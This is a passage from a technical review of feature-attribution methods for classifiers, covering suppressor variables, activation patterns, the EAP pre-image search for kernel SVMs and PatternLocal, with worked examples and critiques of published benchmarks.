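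Only FIRM and the activation pattern assign x₂ zero importance. Wilming and colleagues found that pixel-flipping and partial dependence plots, which show the average score as one feature varies, also assign importance to the suppressor. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use activation patterns to explain neural networks, assign it none.

All the methods that ignore the suppressor use the data as well as the classifier, but using the data is not enough. Shapley values with a conditional average also use it and still give x₂ a share. Knowing that x₁ = 3 raises the expected score from 0 to 0.635, and adding x₂ = 2 raises it to 1. The Shapley value of x₂ is half of the second increase, because x₂ is added after x₁ in only one of the two possible orders and contributes nothing when it is added first.

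The earlier study by Wilming and colleagues tested these methods on 100 datasets of 64-pixel images. The class signal appeared in both left corners and a strong distractor in both upper corners. The researchers trained linear classifiers and measured how often a class-related pixel scored higher than an unrelated one in each map, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6. Activation patterns, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution approached 1. Permutation importance and LRP assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which contained only the signal.

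This is strong evidence that the popular methods do not locate class information when noise is correlated, but weaker evidence that activation patterns work well in general, because the images were linear mixtures of signal and noise, as the derivation assumes. The benchmark also counted a pixel as important only if it was associated with the class, so it could not measure how well a map describes the classifier. PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, which suggests that they revealed little about that image.

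An alternative to correcting the map is to remove the correlations before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. In the two-feature problem, all except partial regression left some weight on the suppressor. Partial regression replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict. For the four samples, it turns x₁ into s and x₂ into x₂ − 0.8x₁ = 0.2d − 0.8s. The sign of the new x₂ alone determines the class, so the new x₂ no longer represents the original sensor. On image data, three of the other transformations improved the maps considerably on average, but not for every attribution method, and partial regression was among the least effective.

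### Does the classifier use the suppressor?

Critics can object that an activation pattern describes the data and not the classifier. The classifier x₁ − x₂ uses x₂. If that sensor fails and always reads 0, the classifier gets two of the four samples wrong. An engineer who trusted the pattern (1, 0) and disconnected the sensor would cause the same failure. The SVM with C = 0.05 has the opposite problem, since its pattern credits a feature that cannot affect the score. This violates the Dummy axiom, which requires such a feature to get zero. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) consider the axiom useful for explaining a particular model but not for studying the data.

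Defenders of the pattern reply that most people read a map as showing where the class information is. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a radiologist who sees a cancer classifier highlight tissue unrelated to cancer. The radiologist may reject the classifier as wrong, although the tissue could be a suppressor that improves the classifier's accuracy. Haufe and colleagues argue that any non-zero entry in a map should mean that the feature is statistically associated with the class. The pattern (1, 0) meets this condition, but the weights (1, −1) do not.

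They also question what it means for a classifier to "use" a feature. Suppose the noise in the sample (3, 2) rises from 2 to 3. Both sensors record the change, so the sample becomes (4, 3) and the score is still 1. x₂ affects the score only if it changes without x₁, as when someone edits (3, 2) to (3, 3) and the score falls to 0. So the formula for the score includes x₂, but the score is unrelated to x₂ across the samples the sensors produce. This matters when auditing a classifier for discrimination, because weight on a person's sex may remove differences between the sexes from the score.

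The example supports both sides. The weights are the right map for predicting what happens if a sensor breaks or an input changes by itself. The activation pattern is better for finding where the signal is, provided that the classifier extracts it cleanly. Using both is more informative than choosing one, since a large weight with a pattern entry near zero is the typical sign of a suppressor.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Shapley values. In a loan dataset, they changed applicants' features to average values in order of claimed importance. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked the features by the version that ignores correlations between features. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional version, which accounts for correlations, found more of the 40. Each test used a measure suited to one of the two purposes,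 so the results illustrate the choice but don't show which purpose matters more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, similarly assigns one version to debugging a model and the other to measuring predictive importance in the data.

However, the defenders' criterion can miss features that are informative only in combination. Neither feature of the four-centre classifier is associated with the class on its own, so the activation pattern over the four centres is (0, 0), although the classifier needs both features. This is one reason extensions to nonlinear classifiers, such as the one in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), use a local surrogate instead of one global pattern.

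Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that examining features one at a time is not enough, but argue that examining them together requires causal knowledge. In their example, both diabetes and a large breakfast raise blood glucose. Among patients with the same glucose level, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast already explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. This is useful for diagnosis, but it would be wrong to conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease. Their method avoids this by measuring how informative breakfast would be if someone set the glucose level artificially, and it assigns carbohydrates no importance. It needs a causal diagram, which the data alone generally cannot provide.

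### Patterns and causes

An activation pattern does not show that a feature causes the class. In the two-sensor example, suppose s reflects whether a volunteer is looking at a face. The pattern is nonzero only at x₁, but changing the voltage at that sensor would not change whether the volunteer is looking at a face.

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) explains that the causal conclusions one can draw depend on the experiment. If the class is a stimulus that the experimenters choose at random, any brain signal associated with it must be an effect of it, directly or through other signals. If the class is a later response, such as moving the left or right hand, an associated signal may cause the movement, or an earlier process may cause both.

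Weights are harder to interpret causally, even with a random stimulus. A suppressor has a non-zero weight without being an effect of the stimulus. An effect of the stimulus can also have zero weight. If the stimulus affects x₁ and x₁ affects x₂, then x₂ is an effect of the stimulus, but its weight can be zero because it adds no information about the stimulus once x₁ is known.

Comparing the two kinds of evidence can separate direct effects from indirect ones. If a signal is associated with a random stimulus but does not help to predict it once the other signals are known, the stimulus affects that signal only indirectly. Weichwald and colleagues applied this reasoning to EEG recordings of people instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They concluded that the instruction directly affected rhythms over the sensorimotor cortex, the visual cortex or both, and that it affected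 the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex only through other brain areas.

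## Applying the correction once, for the whole kernel classifier

An RBF classifier has no weights on its input features, so the formula Σₓw does not apply to it directly. For a linear classifier, Σₓw equals the covariance of each feature with the classifier's score. An RBF classifier also produces a score, so the same covariance can be computed for it.

### Covariance with the score

The simplest global covariance correction is therefore

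aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

The correction for the whole classifier takes the covariance between each feature and the classifier's scores across all training samples. Neuroimaging researchers do the same with kernel ridge regression, a kernel method that predicts a number instead of a class. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* computes the covariance of each brain connection with the model's predictions and averages the result over 40 splits of the data. *Multilayer meta-matching* uses such a map as a proxy for the true importance of each connection and checks other models against it.

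The covariance works well when a feature pushes the score in roughly the same direction everywhere. For example, for the two-centre classifier with support vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and with the four corners as the dataset, the covariances are (0.49, 0), which correctly gives all the credit to x₁.

Applying the correction once fails for the four-centre classifier. The scores at the centres are the class labels times 0.748, and neither feature covaries with the labels, so the map is (0, 0).

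This is the same cancellation that spoiled the mean gradient. If the features are normally distributed, Cov(x, f(x)) exactly equals Σₓ times the mean gradient, by Stein's lemma. The correction removes the effect of correlated noise from the mean gradient, but can't recover anything the averaging has already cancelled.

### Building the pattern in feature space

One way to avoid the cancellation is to apply the correction in feature space, where the classifier is linear. The product x₁x₂ has its own coordinate there, and in the four-centre data that coordinate covaries with the score. Zhang, Treder and colleagues (2024) call their version of this idea the Estimated Activation Pattern (EAP) in their conference paper, *Fast Explanation of RBF-Kernel SVM Models Using Activation Patterns*. Their journal paper of the same year extends it to other kernels.

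The method multiplies the feature-space weight vector, w = Σ βᵢΦ(xᵢ), by the covariance matrix of the training samples' images Φ(xᵢ). Nobody can write out that matrix for an RBF kernel, but the result is a weighted sum of the n training images:

pattern = Σ pᵢΦ(xᵢ), with P = (1/n) H K β

P is the list of coefficients pᵢ. K is a table of kernel values with one row per training sample and one column per support vector. H is the centring matrix, which subtracts the mean of a list of n numbers from each number in the list.

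The formula is easier to understand from right to left. Kβ lists the score of every training sample, without the offset b. H subtracts the mean score. So

pᵢ = (f(xᵢ) − mean score)/n

and the pattern is Cov(Φ(x), f(x)). It is the same covariance as before, with each sample replaced by its image in feature space. For the four-centre classifier, pᵢ is 0.187 at the two positive centres and −0.187 at the two negative ones.

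Anyone implementing the method from the papers needs to correct some misprints. Both papers give the RBF kernel as exp(||x₁ − x₂||²/γ), without the minus sign, which would make the most distant samples the most similar. Their γ also divides the squared distance, whereas in scikit-learn, which Zhang and colleagues used to train the classifiers, γ multiplies it. The conference paper's loop continues only while the error is changing by less than the threshold, so as printed it would never start. The journal paper has the correct inequality.

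### Searching for an input

The pattern has infinitely many coordinates, but a map needs one number per feature, so EAP looks for an input z whose image Φ(z) is as close as possible to the pattern. This is the pre-image problem. *Preimage Problem in Kernel-Based Machine Learning* (Honeine and Richard, 2011) explains that it rarely has an exact solution. With an RBF kernel, the image of an input corresponds to a single Gaussian bump centred on that input, and a sum of bumps with different centres is not a single bump.

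Because k(z, z) = 1, the squared distance to minimise is

||pattern||² + 1 − 2 Σ pᵢk(xᵢ, z)

Only the last sum depends on z, so the best z is the one that makes it largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation with z on both sides, which the method solves by repeated substitution:

z ← Σ pᵢk(xᵢ, z)xᵢ / Σ pᵢk(xᵢ, z)

In the journal paper, the search goes like this:

1. Draw a random starting point from a standard normal distribution.
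2. Apply the update repeatedly.
3. Stop when the squared distance changes by less than 0.1%, or after 1,000 updates.
4. Take the absolute value of each entry of z and rescale the entries to run from 0 to 1.

The conference version keeps the three points from a run that have the smallest distance and averages their absolute values. It also recommends several runs from different starts.

The update comes from *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues), which used it to clean up noisy images of handwritten digits. The paper compares it to estimating the centre of a cluster. The update moves z towards samples with positive coefficients and away from samples with negative ones. For EAP, the sum being maximised is Cov(k(x, z), f(x)), so the search is for the point z where closeness to z covaries most strongly with a high score. The result is a location, something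 like a typical high-scoring sample, whereas a linear activation pattern is a direction.

Later work on denoising found the search unreliable. Abrahamsen and Hansen, in *Input Space Regularization Stabilizes Pre-Images for Kernel PCA De-Noising*, ran it from 40 starting points on each of 400 noisy digits. With a narrow kernel (large γ), the 40 answers for the same digit could be far apart. They fixed this by penalising distance from the noisy digit, but EAP has no particular sample to stay close to. Honeine and Richard tried the search on ten noisy digits and judged it unsuitable even after 10,000 updates, which took up to an hour. One alternative gave better images in 1.5 seconds.

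### The search on the four-centre classifier

Zhang and colleagues do not analyse where the search ends up, but for the four-centre classifier it can be worked out by hand. The update simplifies to

z₁ ← coth z₁, z₂ ← coth z₂

where coth is cosh divided by sinh. Starting from (0.5, 2), the search moves to (2.16, 1.04), then (1.03, 1.29), then (1.29, 1.16), and settles at (1.2, 1.2), the peak of the score in that corner. From the opposite corner it settles at (−1.2, −1.2).

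Coth keeps the sign of its argument, so the search never leaves the quadrant where it starts. If z₁ starts positive and z₂ starts negative, the search ends at (1.2, −1.2), where the score is lowest. The squared distance to the pattern there is 1.40, the largest value anywhere, compared with 0.81 at (1.2, 1.2). Half of all random starts end this way, at the worst match instead of the best.

The general formula causes the problem because reversing the sign of every pᵢ changes the sign of both the numerator and denominator, so the update is the same for the pattern and its negative. *Theoretical insights on the pre-image resolution in machine learning* (2024) proves that the update is a form of Newton's method, which searches for points where the slope is zero, whether they are peaks or troughs. Mika and colleagues avoid the problem because their target comes from a real sample, which makes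 the denominator positive near the best answer and gives a sensible starting point. But in EAP, the coefficients always sum to zero and the starting point is random.

A simple safeguard is to discard any run that ends with a negative denominator. Keeping the three points with the smallest distance does not help, because in a run heading for the worst match, those points have converged least.

With standard normal starts, about one run in 25 fails altogether. If either coordinate starts within about 0.025 of zero, the next point is about 40 units away, where a computer rounds every kernel value to zero and the update becomes 0/0.

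Once the signs are removed, all the runs that converge give the same map, with a value of 1.2 for both x₁ and x₂. This map describes the whole dataset correctly and improves on the (0, 0) from the simple covariance. But a single input represents the pattern only loosely, since the image of (1.2, 1.2) in feature space is 63 degrees away from the pattern. The map also hides the signs and the differences between samples, as the squared gradient map does.

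### Does EAP ignore a suppressor?

The correction is meant to give suppressor variables no credit. When γ is small, EAP does this as well as the linear activation pattern, because the sum it maximises is close to a linear function of z multiplied by a wide bell curve. The z that maximises it points in the direction of Cov(x, f(x)) and has length 1/√(2γ). For a nearly linear classifier, the map is therefore the linear pattern without its signs.

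Applying the correction once can go wrong with a larger γ. The two-sensor example has four samples, (3, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−3, −2), and its second sensor records only noise. With both features standardised, an RBF SVM trained with C = 100 has a large enough C to score every sample exactly 1 or −1.

| γ | Cov(x, f(x)) | Where the search ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.45, 0) | (3.31, 0.02) |
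| 0.5 | (0.45, 0) | (1.91, 0.97) or (0.17, −1.18) |

The search can also end at the mirror images of these points, with both signs reversed. With γ = 0.5, scikit-learn's default for two standardised features, EAP gives the suppressor either half as much credit as the informative sensor or seven times as much, depending on where the search starts. The simple covariance gives the suppressor no credit in either case.

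The positive samples form two separate groups, one with high noise and one with low noise. A narrow kernel makes the search settle near one group, and that group's typical noise level then counts as importance.

Real noise seldom takes only two values, so this example is harsh. If the noise is normally distributed, there are many samples and the classifier still scores each one 1 or −1, then each class is a single cloud and the search gives x₂ exactly zero for any γ. So EAP should do well when noise spreads each class smoothly around its centre, and less well when a class splits into groups that differ in irrelevant features.

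### Results on simulated EEG

Zhang and colleagues tested the method under conditions close to the favourable case. Each simulated EEG dataset had 1,000 samples from 30 channels, with a single peak in the signal, and the classifier used each channel's average over the peak. In the conference paper, one class had peaks of ±1 times a fixed signal pattern and the other had peaks of ±0.5 times the same pattern, so the classes differed in the size of the peak but not in its average. Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) would be close to zero here, as it is for the four-centre classifier, so this tests what the feature-space version adds.

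The first experiment placed the signal in six randomly chosen channels and mixed it with Gaussian noise at three times the signal's weight. The second added a distractor, a signal that varied independently of the class and had its own fixed pattern across the channels. The researchers ranked the channels using EAP, permutation importance, LIME and SHAP (specifically KernelSHAP, a sampling method), then correlated each ranking with the true one.

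EAP had the highest rank correlation in both experiments and varied less between datasets. All the methods roughly located the signal, but the other three assigned more importance to the distractor. In the journal paper, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments with polynomial and sigmoid kernels and found that EAP's maps changed less between kernels than the other methods' maps did. They also noticed that EAP sometimes highlighted more channels than the signal occupied.

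These results are good evidence that EAP can find a nonlinear signal in Gaussian noise, but the design suits EAP unusually well. A typical sample with a large peak is the signal pattern or its negative, and taking absolute values makes the two identical. If the large-peak class had contained two unrelated patterns, a single run would probably have found only one.

The choice of comparison methods also matters. LIME, SHAP and permutation importance assign importance to suppressors even in linear classifiers, so it is unsurprising that they did the same for the distractor here. Two other useful comparisons would have been a squared sensitivity map and the covariance of each channel's squared value with the score, which picks up differences in peak size.

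### Faces and scrambled faces

The real data came from 16 people who looked at pictures of faces and scrambled faces while researchers recorded EEG from 70 channels and MEG from 102. Each person had about 290 trials per class. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each person on the average signal in two time windows, around 100 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and then averaged the maps over the 16 people.

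Nobody knows the true map for such data, so the results were compared with earlier studies. For EEG in the later window, those studies report a stronger response to faces over the sides of the back of the head, especially on the right, and little difference in the middle. In the conference paper, EAP highlighted mainly the right side, while the other three methods mainly highlighted the middle.

This supports using EAP to locate class information, because the earlier studies compared each channel's signal between conditions. It is not evidence about how the classifiers worked, since they may well use the middle channels to cancel noise.

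The MEG results are less clear. The conference paper concludes that all four methods partly agree with earlier work. In the early window, its EAP map peaked over the right temporal area, while the journal paper's map for the same kernel highlighted the back of the head, as the other methods did. The difference may come from the data, since the journal paper used a slightly shorter window and only famous faces, or from the random starts. Comparing maps from repeated runs would show which explanation is right.

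### Iris flowers

The conference paper also includes a small, easily checked test on the iris dataset, using four measurements of 50 flowers from each of two species, versicolor and virginica. The researchers rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. The last row of the table is not in the paper. It shows their t-tests, which compare the species on one measurement at a time, converted into correlations with the species and rescaled in the same way.

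| Map | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.04 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.08 | 0 | 0.66 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.07 | 0 | 0.62 | 1 |
| EAP | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Correlation with species | 0.36 | 0 | 0.92 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that only EAP identifies sepal length as useful. Sepal length differs clearly between the species (p = 0.00000017). But a classifier that already has the petal measurements may gain little from it, so the low values from the other methods are not necessarily mistakes.

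The zeros for sepal width come from the rescaling, which always sets the lowest entry to 0. Before rescaling, sepal width has a correlation of 0.31 with the species, compared with 0.49 for sepal length. A zero in such a map therefore marks the least important of these features, not necessarily an unimportant one.

EAP's row is much closer to the correlations than the other three rows are. An activation pattern should achieve this, but here computing the correlations gives almost the same result without a classifier or a search.

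### Run times

EAP is fast because it computes one map for the whole dataset. The conference paper gives these times, in seconds, on a desktop computer:

| Data | EAP | Permutation importance | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First EEG simulation | 2.24 | 4.03 | 554.44 | 18,414 |
| Real EEG, early window | 2.30 | 10.93 | 752.26 | 11,763 |
| Iris | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.33 | 42.95 |

In the first simulation, EAP took about 1/8,200 of the time that SHAP did. However, the researchers ran LIME and SHAP on all 1,000 training samples and then averaged the absolute values. Each map took about 0.55 seconds with LIME and 18 seconds with SHAP. LIME would therefore be quicker than EAP for a single prediction, and EAP does not explain individual predictions.

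The LIME figure is also uncertain. The journal paper gives 75.79 seconds for the first simulation instead of 554.44, although the other three times are identical to the hundredth of a second. EAP is therefore either 34 or 248 times as fast as LIME. The comparison with SHAP is out of date because computing exact Shapley values for RBF kernels no longer requires sampling coalitions.

Most of EAP's computation goes into finding P and updating the search. Finding P requires one kernel value for every pair of a training sample and a support vector, the same as scoring the whole training set. Each search update requires one more kernel value per training sample. The simple covariance needs only the scores, so it takes less computation, and it has no random start. It makes sense to compute it first and to run EAP if the covariances are close to zero for a classifier that predicts well.

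### Towards a local version

Both papers list the lack of explanations for single samples as a limitation and propose a local version as future work. According to the journal paper, a map for one sample or a small group may be preferable because one class may contain several different patterns. This reason applies directly to the four-centre classifier. As of December 2026, Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have published a local EAP.

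PatternLocal, a method by Gjølbye and colleagues, takes a local linear surrogate and corrects its weights for correlated noise, instead of working in feature space. It needs no pre-image search because the surrogate's weights already apply to the input features.

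## Applying the correction around each sample

A global covariance correction fails on the four-centre classifier because covariances from different regions cancel. The covariance between x₁ and the score is zero over all four centres but 0.748 over the two centres with x₂ = 1. A correction that uses only part of the data can recover covariance that cancels in the global correction.

PatternNet is an early method of this kind. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) proposes it as a remedy after showing that several popular explanation methods give the wrong answer even for a linear model. A typical unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on only if the sum is positive. PatternNet estimates one activation pattern from the inputs that make the unit active and another from the rest. To explain a prediction, it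 works back from the output one layer at a time, as a gradient computation does, but uses the active-state patterns in place of the weights.

An RBF classifier has no units that switch on and off, so PatternNet does not apply to it directly. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) presents another extension, for models that add up a separate function of each feature. No such model can classify the data as the four-centre classifier does, for the same reason that a linear model can't.

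### PatternLocal step by step

PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, gives every sample its own neighbourhood and works with any classifier. To explain a sample x₀:

1. Fit a linear surrogate at x₀ and keep its slopes w. LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient map can supply them.
2. Give each training sample xᵢ a weight that falls with distance, such as exp(−||xᵢ − x₀||²/(2h²)), where h is the bandwidth.
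3. Compute the surrogate's output w·xᵢ for every training sample.
4. Using the weights, compute the covariance of each feature with that output, and divide by the output's variance plus a constant λ.

In one line, the map is

a = Cov_h(x, w·x) / (Var_h(w·x) + λ)

where the subscript h means that every average uses the weights from step 2. With λ = 0, the entry for a feature is the amount by which that feature rises, on average near x₀, when the surrogate's output rises by 1. The constant λ stops the division from blowing up when the output hardly varies. Because the denominator is the same for every feature, λ changes the length of the map but not the ranking. Gjølbye and colleagues also offer a version with a different penalty, which sets an entry to zero if its covariance is no larger than λ/2.

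Step 4 uses the covariance with the surrogate's output rather than with the true class, because using the class would explain the task regardless of what the classifier had learned about it. The computation doesn't require a full covariance matrix, which would have 3.7 million entries for the 1,920 EEG features of Tuckute and colleagues. It takes two passes over the training samples, one to find the weighted means and another to find the covariances.

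PatternLocal gives (2.14, 2.14) at (1, 1) and (−2.14, 2.14) at (1, −1) for the four-centre classifier, with the gradient map as surrogate, the four centres as data and λ = 0. For any h, each result is the gradient map multiplied by a constant, because the two features are uncorrelated in each neighbourhood and there is no shared noise to correct. The global correction gave (0, 0) for the same classifier and data.

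PatternLocal does not repair saturation. At (2, 2) the gradient points back towards the centres, and the corrected map does too.

### Centring on the local mean

The covariance has to use deviations from the means of the neighbourhood, not the means of the dataset. Gjølbye and colleagues first derive a weighted average of the products of x and w·x, which equals the covariance only if both have a weighted mean of zero, and they assume that this holds. Standardising the features gives them a mean of zero over the whole dataset, but a neighbourhood away from the centre of the data has a different mean.

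The two-centre classifier, with support vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1), illustrates the problem. Its gradient at (1, 1) is (0.271, 0), so the surrogate does not depend on x₂. With the four corners as data and h = 1, the corner at (1, 1) gets a weight of 1, its two neighbours get 0.135 each and the opposite corner gets 0.018. The weighted mean of each feature is then 0.76, although the unweighted mean is zero.

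Subtracting the local means removes all credit from x₂, which would otherwise get 58% as much as x₁ because both features tend to be positive near (1, 1). Shrinking the neighbourhood to h = 0.5 raises the uncentred figure to 99.9%. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, an uncentred map becomes proportional to the sample, so it gives the most credit to the features with the largest values, regardless of the classifier.

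### How wide the neighbourhood has to be

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem that combines the four-centre arrangement with a suppressor variable:

x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d

The class is the sign of s₁s₂. The signals s₁ and s₂ and the noise d are independent and normally distributed, and s₁ and s₂ have variance 1. The third sensor records only noise, but a classifier needs it to recover the signals from the other two. The ideal score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂, and its gradient is

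w = (x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃)

At the sample (−1, 1, 0), the gradient is (1, −1, −2). Its largest entry belongs to the sensor that records only noise.

The surrogate's coefficients satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0 for every sample. The covariances of x₃ with x₁, x₂ and x₃ are var d, −var d and var d, so its covariance with the surrogate's output is var d · (w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = 0. The same calculation leaves w₁ and w₂ unchanged. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal gives (w₁, w₂, 0) for any weights that depend only on distance.

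However, these are the covariances of the whole dataset, and a neighbourhood has different ones. The following correction is not in their paper, but it takes only a 3 × 3 matrix to check. If the data are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ and the weights are Gaussian with width h, the weighted covariance matrix is

Σ_h = (Σ⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose d also has variance 1. At the sample (−1, 1, 0), the size of the entry for x₃ relative to the entry for x₁ is then exactly 2/(1 + h²):

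| Bandwidth h | Correlation of x₁ and x₃ nearby | Map, scaled so that x₁ gets 1 |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | (1, −1, −2) |
| 1 | 0.38 | (1, −1, −1) |
| 3 | 0.64 | (1, −1, −0.2) |
| 10 | 0.70 | (1, −1, −0.02) |
| whole dataset | 0.71 | (1, −1, 0) |

A narrow neighbourhood therefore restores the raw gradient. The correction depends on detecting the noise that x₁ and x₃ share, but samples close to x₀ in all three features have similar noise. Little shared variation remains among them, so the surrogate's large weight on x₃ goes uncorrected. In a simulation of this problem with 2,500 samples, Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal gave x₃ almost no importance, which, according to the formula, requires a wide neighbourhood.

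The same formula applies to other data: along any principal direction, a variance of v in the whole dataset becomes vh²/(v + h²) in the neighbourhood. The correction is accurate only if h² is much larger than v in the directions of the shared noise, and noise that many features share has a large v. For example, if 100 features all contain the same noise with variance 1, the variance along their common direction is 100, so h has to be well above 10.

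Narrow neighbourhoods are harmless in the special case where the samples in them have identical noise, which almost never happens when noise is continuous. In the two-sensor example with samples (3, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−3, −2), a neighbourhood of width 1 around (3, 2) effectively contains only that sample and (1, 2). Their noise is identical, so x₂ does not vary between them and gets no credit.

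With many features, the range of widths h that are neither too narrow nor too wide may be small. In the EEG data of Tuckute and colleagues, two uncorrelated trials are at a squared distance of 3,840. With h = 10, each uncorrelated trial gets a weight of about five billionths, so a trial may have no neighbours but itself. With h = 30, each gets a weight of about 0.12, and the neighbourhood is nearly the whole dataset. Gjølbye and colleagues address this by first reducing the number of features, for instance by grouping pixels into patches called superpixels. The patches or other reduced features need to mean the same thing in every training sample.

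PatternLocal can still produce a local map when its covariance is computed over a wide neighbourhood, because the surrogate can be fitted over a narrower one. The formulas in the paper use the same weights for both, but Gjølbye and colleagues chose the two widths separately in their experiments. In the example above, the best choice is to fit the surrogate locally and compute the covariance from most of the data, since the sensors share noise in the same way everywhere and only the gradient differs between samples.

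### Tests on images with known answers

The main test of PatternLocal uses a benchmark from *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023). Each dataset contains 40,000 greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels, in which a T or L shape made of four square blocks appears on a noisy background. The true map of an image marks the pixels where the class-related shapes can or do appear.

In the first of the four tasks, which is linear, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. The second task uses the same shapes but multiplies them with the background instead of adding them to it. In the third, called "rigid", the shape's position and rotation are random. The fourth, XOR, is the four-centre problem with a shape in place of each feature. Every XOR image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the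 two match, so no single pixel is associated with the class.

The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so a pixel just outside a shape can act as a suppressor by helping a classifier cancel the noise inside the shape.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on linear models and two kinds of neural network. No method was best overall, and most did worse with smoothed noise than with white noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter that ignores the classifier beat nearly every explanation method on the rigid and XOR tasks. PatternNet and the related PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, but less well on most of the other nonlinear problems, especially when the shapes moved. Clark and colleagues suggest that these two methods learn the complete shapes from the data,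 which helps only if the shapes always appear in the same places.

Gjølbye and colleagues used the linear, rigid and XOR tasks with white and smoothed noise, and varied the strength of the signal. They compared PatternLocal with LIME, two edge filters and five methods for neural networks, including integrated gradients. All the networks were more than 90% accurate. There were two measures, both lower for better maps:

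- **Transport distance** (earth mover's distance) is how far one would have to move the importance in a map, on average, to place it on the true pixels. The unit is the largest distance between two pixels in the image.
- **Misplaced share** (importance mass error) is the fraction of the importance that lies outside the true pixels.

PatternLocal was clearly the best method on the XOR and rigid tasks, except on the rigid task with smoothed noise. There it beat the other explanation methods, but the edge filters did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the sharp outlines of the shapes.

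A smaller experiment tests the correction more directly. On XOR images of 8 × 8 pixels, Gjølbye and colleagues kept the signal strength constant and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. The other methods' maps got worse as the share of smoothed noise grew, while PatternLocal's stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if PatternLocal removes the effect of suppressors.

Removing suppressors can't fully explain the good results, because the improvement in the example images was most obvious with white noise, which contains no suppressors. The covariance probably also helps because of how the XOR images are made. All the pixels of a shape become lighter or darker together, so computing their covariance with the surrogate's output spreads importance from any pixel in the shape to the rest of it. This raises the benchmark score because the true maps contain the whole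 shape. If a network used only one corner of the T, its map would still show the entire T. The map would correctly show where the class information is, but it would be a poor description of the network.

The choice of settings is a bigger problem for users of the method. For each dataset and network, an automatic search tried 200 combinations of settings and kept the one whose maps were closest to the true maps on a set of validation images. For PatternLocal, the search covered the bandwidth h (from 0.5 to 30), λ, the surrogate's width and the shape of the weighting function. LIME had one setting to tune, and three of the methods for neural networks had none. A researcher with real data has no true maps to tune against, and in the three-sensor example changing h from 1 to 10 makes the difference between removing half of the suppressor's credit and removing almost all of it. The results therefore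 don't show how well PatternLocal works when the bandwidth has to be guessed.

### Artificial brain lesions

The second test is less favourable to PatternLocal. Its images are 128 × 128 pixel slices from brain scans of healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions added to each at random positions. The lesions in an image are either all compact or all irregular, and a network has to classify which. The training set had 2,500 images, far fewer than the 16,384 pixels in each image, so Gjølbye and colleagues applied PatternLocal and LIME to superpixels.

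They scored each map twice, once in full and once with only the regions whose importance was above 0.9 out of 1. The table lists five of the nine methods, and lower values are better.

| Method | Transport distance, full map | Transport distance, top regions | Misplaced share, full map | Misplaced share, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
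| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

On full maps, PatternLocal did worse than every other method except LIME, and even the two edge filters beat it. Gjølbye and colleagues explain that superpixel maps assign moderate importance to many irrelevant patches, which adds up, and that people mostly look at the strongest regions. When only those regions are compared, PatternLocal has the shortest transport distance of all nine methods. It also kept an average of 2.5 superpixels per image, compared with 4.5 for LIME.

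Integrated gradients still does better on the misplaced share, even in the top regions, but its score there varies widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.428 compared with 0.057 for PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues take this to mean that the few strongest pixels of the gradient-based methods fall in the right place only about half the time. PatternLocal is at a disadvantage on this measure because it uses superpixels, and a patch that overlaps a lesion usually also includes healthy tissue.

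The results on full lesion maps contradict the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. The comparison with LIME is the fairest here, since both methods use the same superpixels and differ mainly in the correction. The correction made very little difference on full maps (0.166 against 0.171) but nearly halved the transport distance in the top regions. The gain on full maps may be small partly because the lesions appear in different places in each image, so an image's neighbours contain little information about where its own lesions are.

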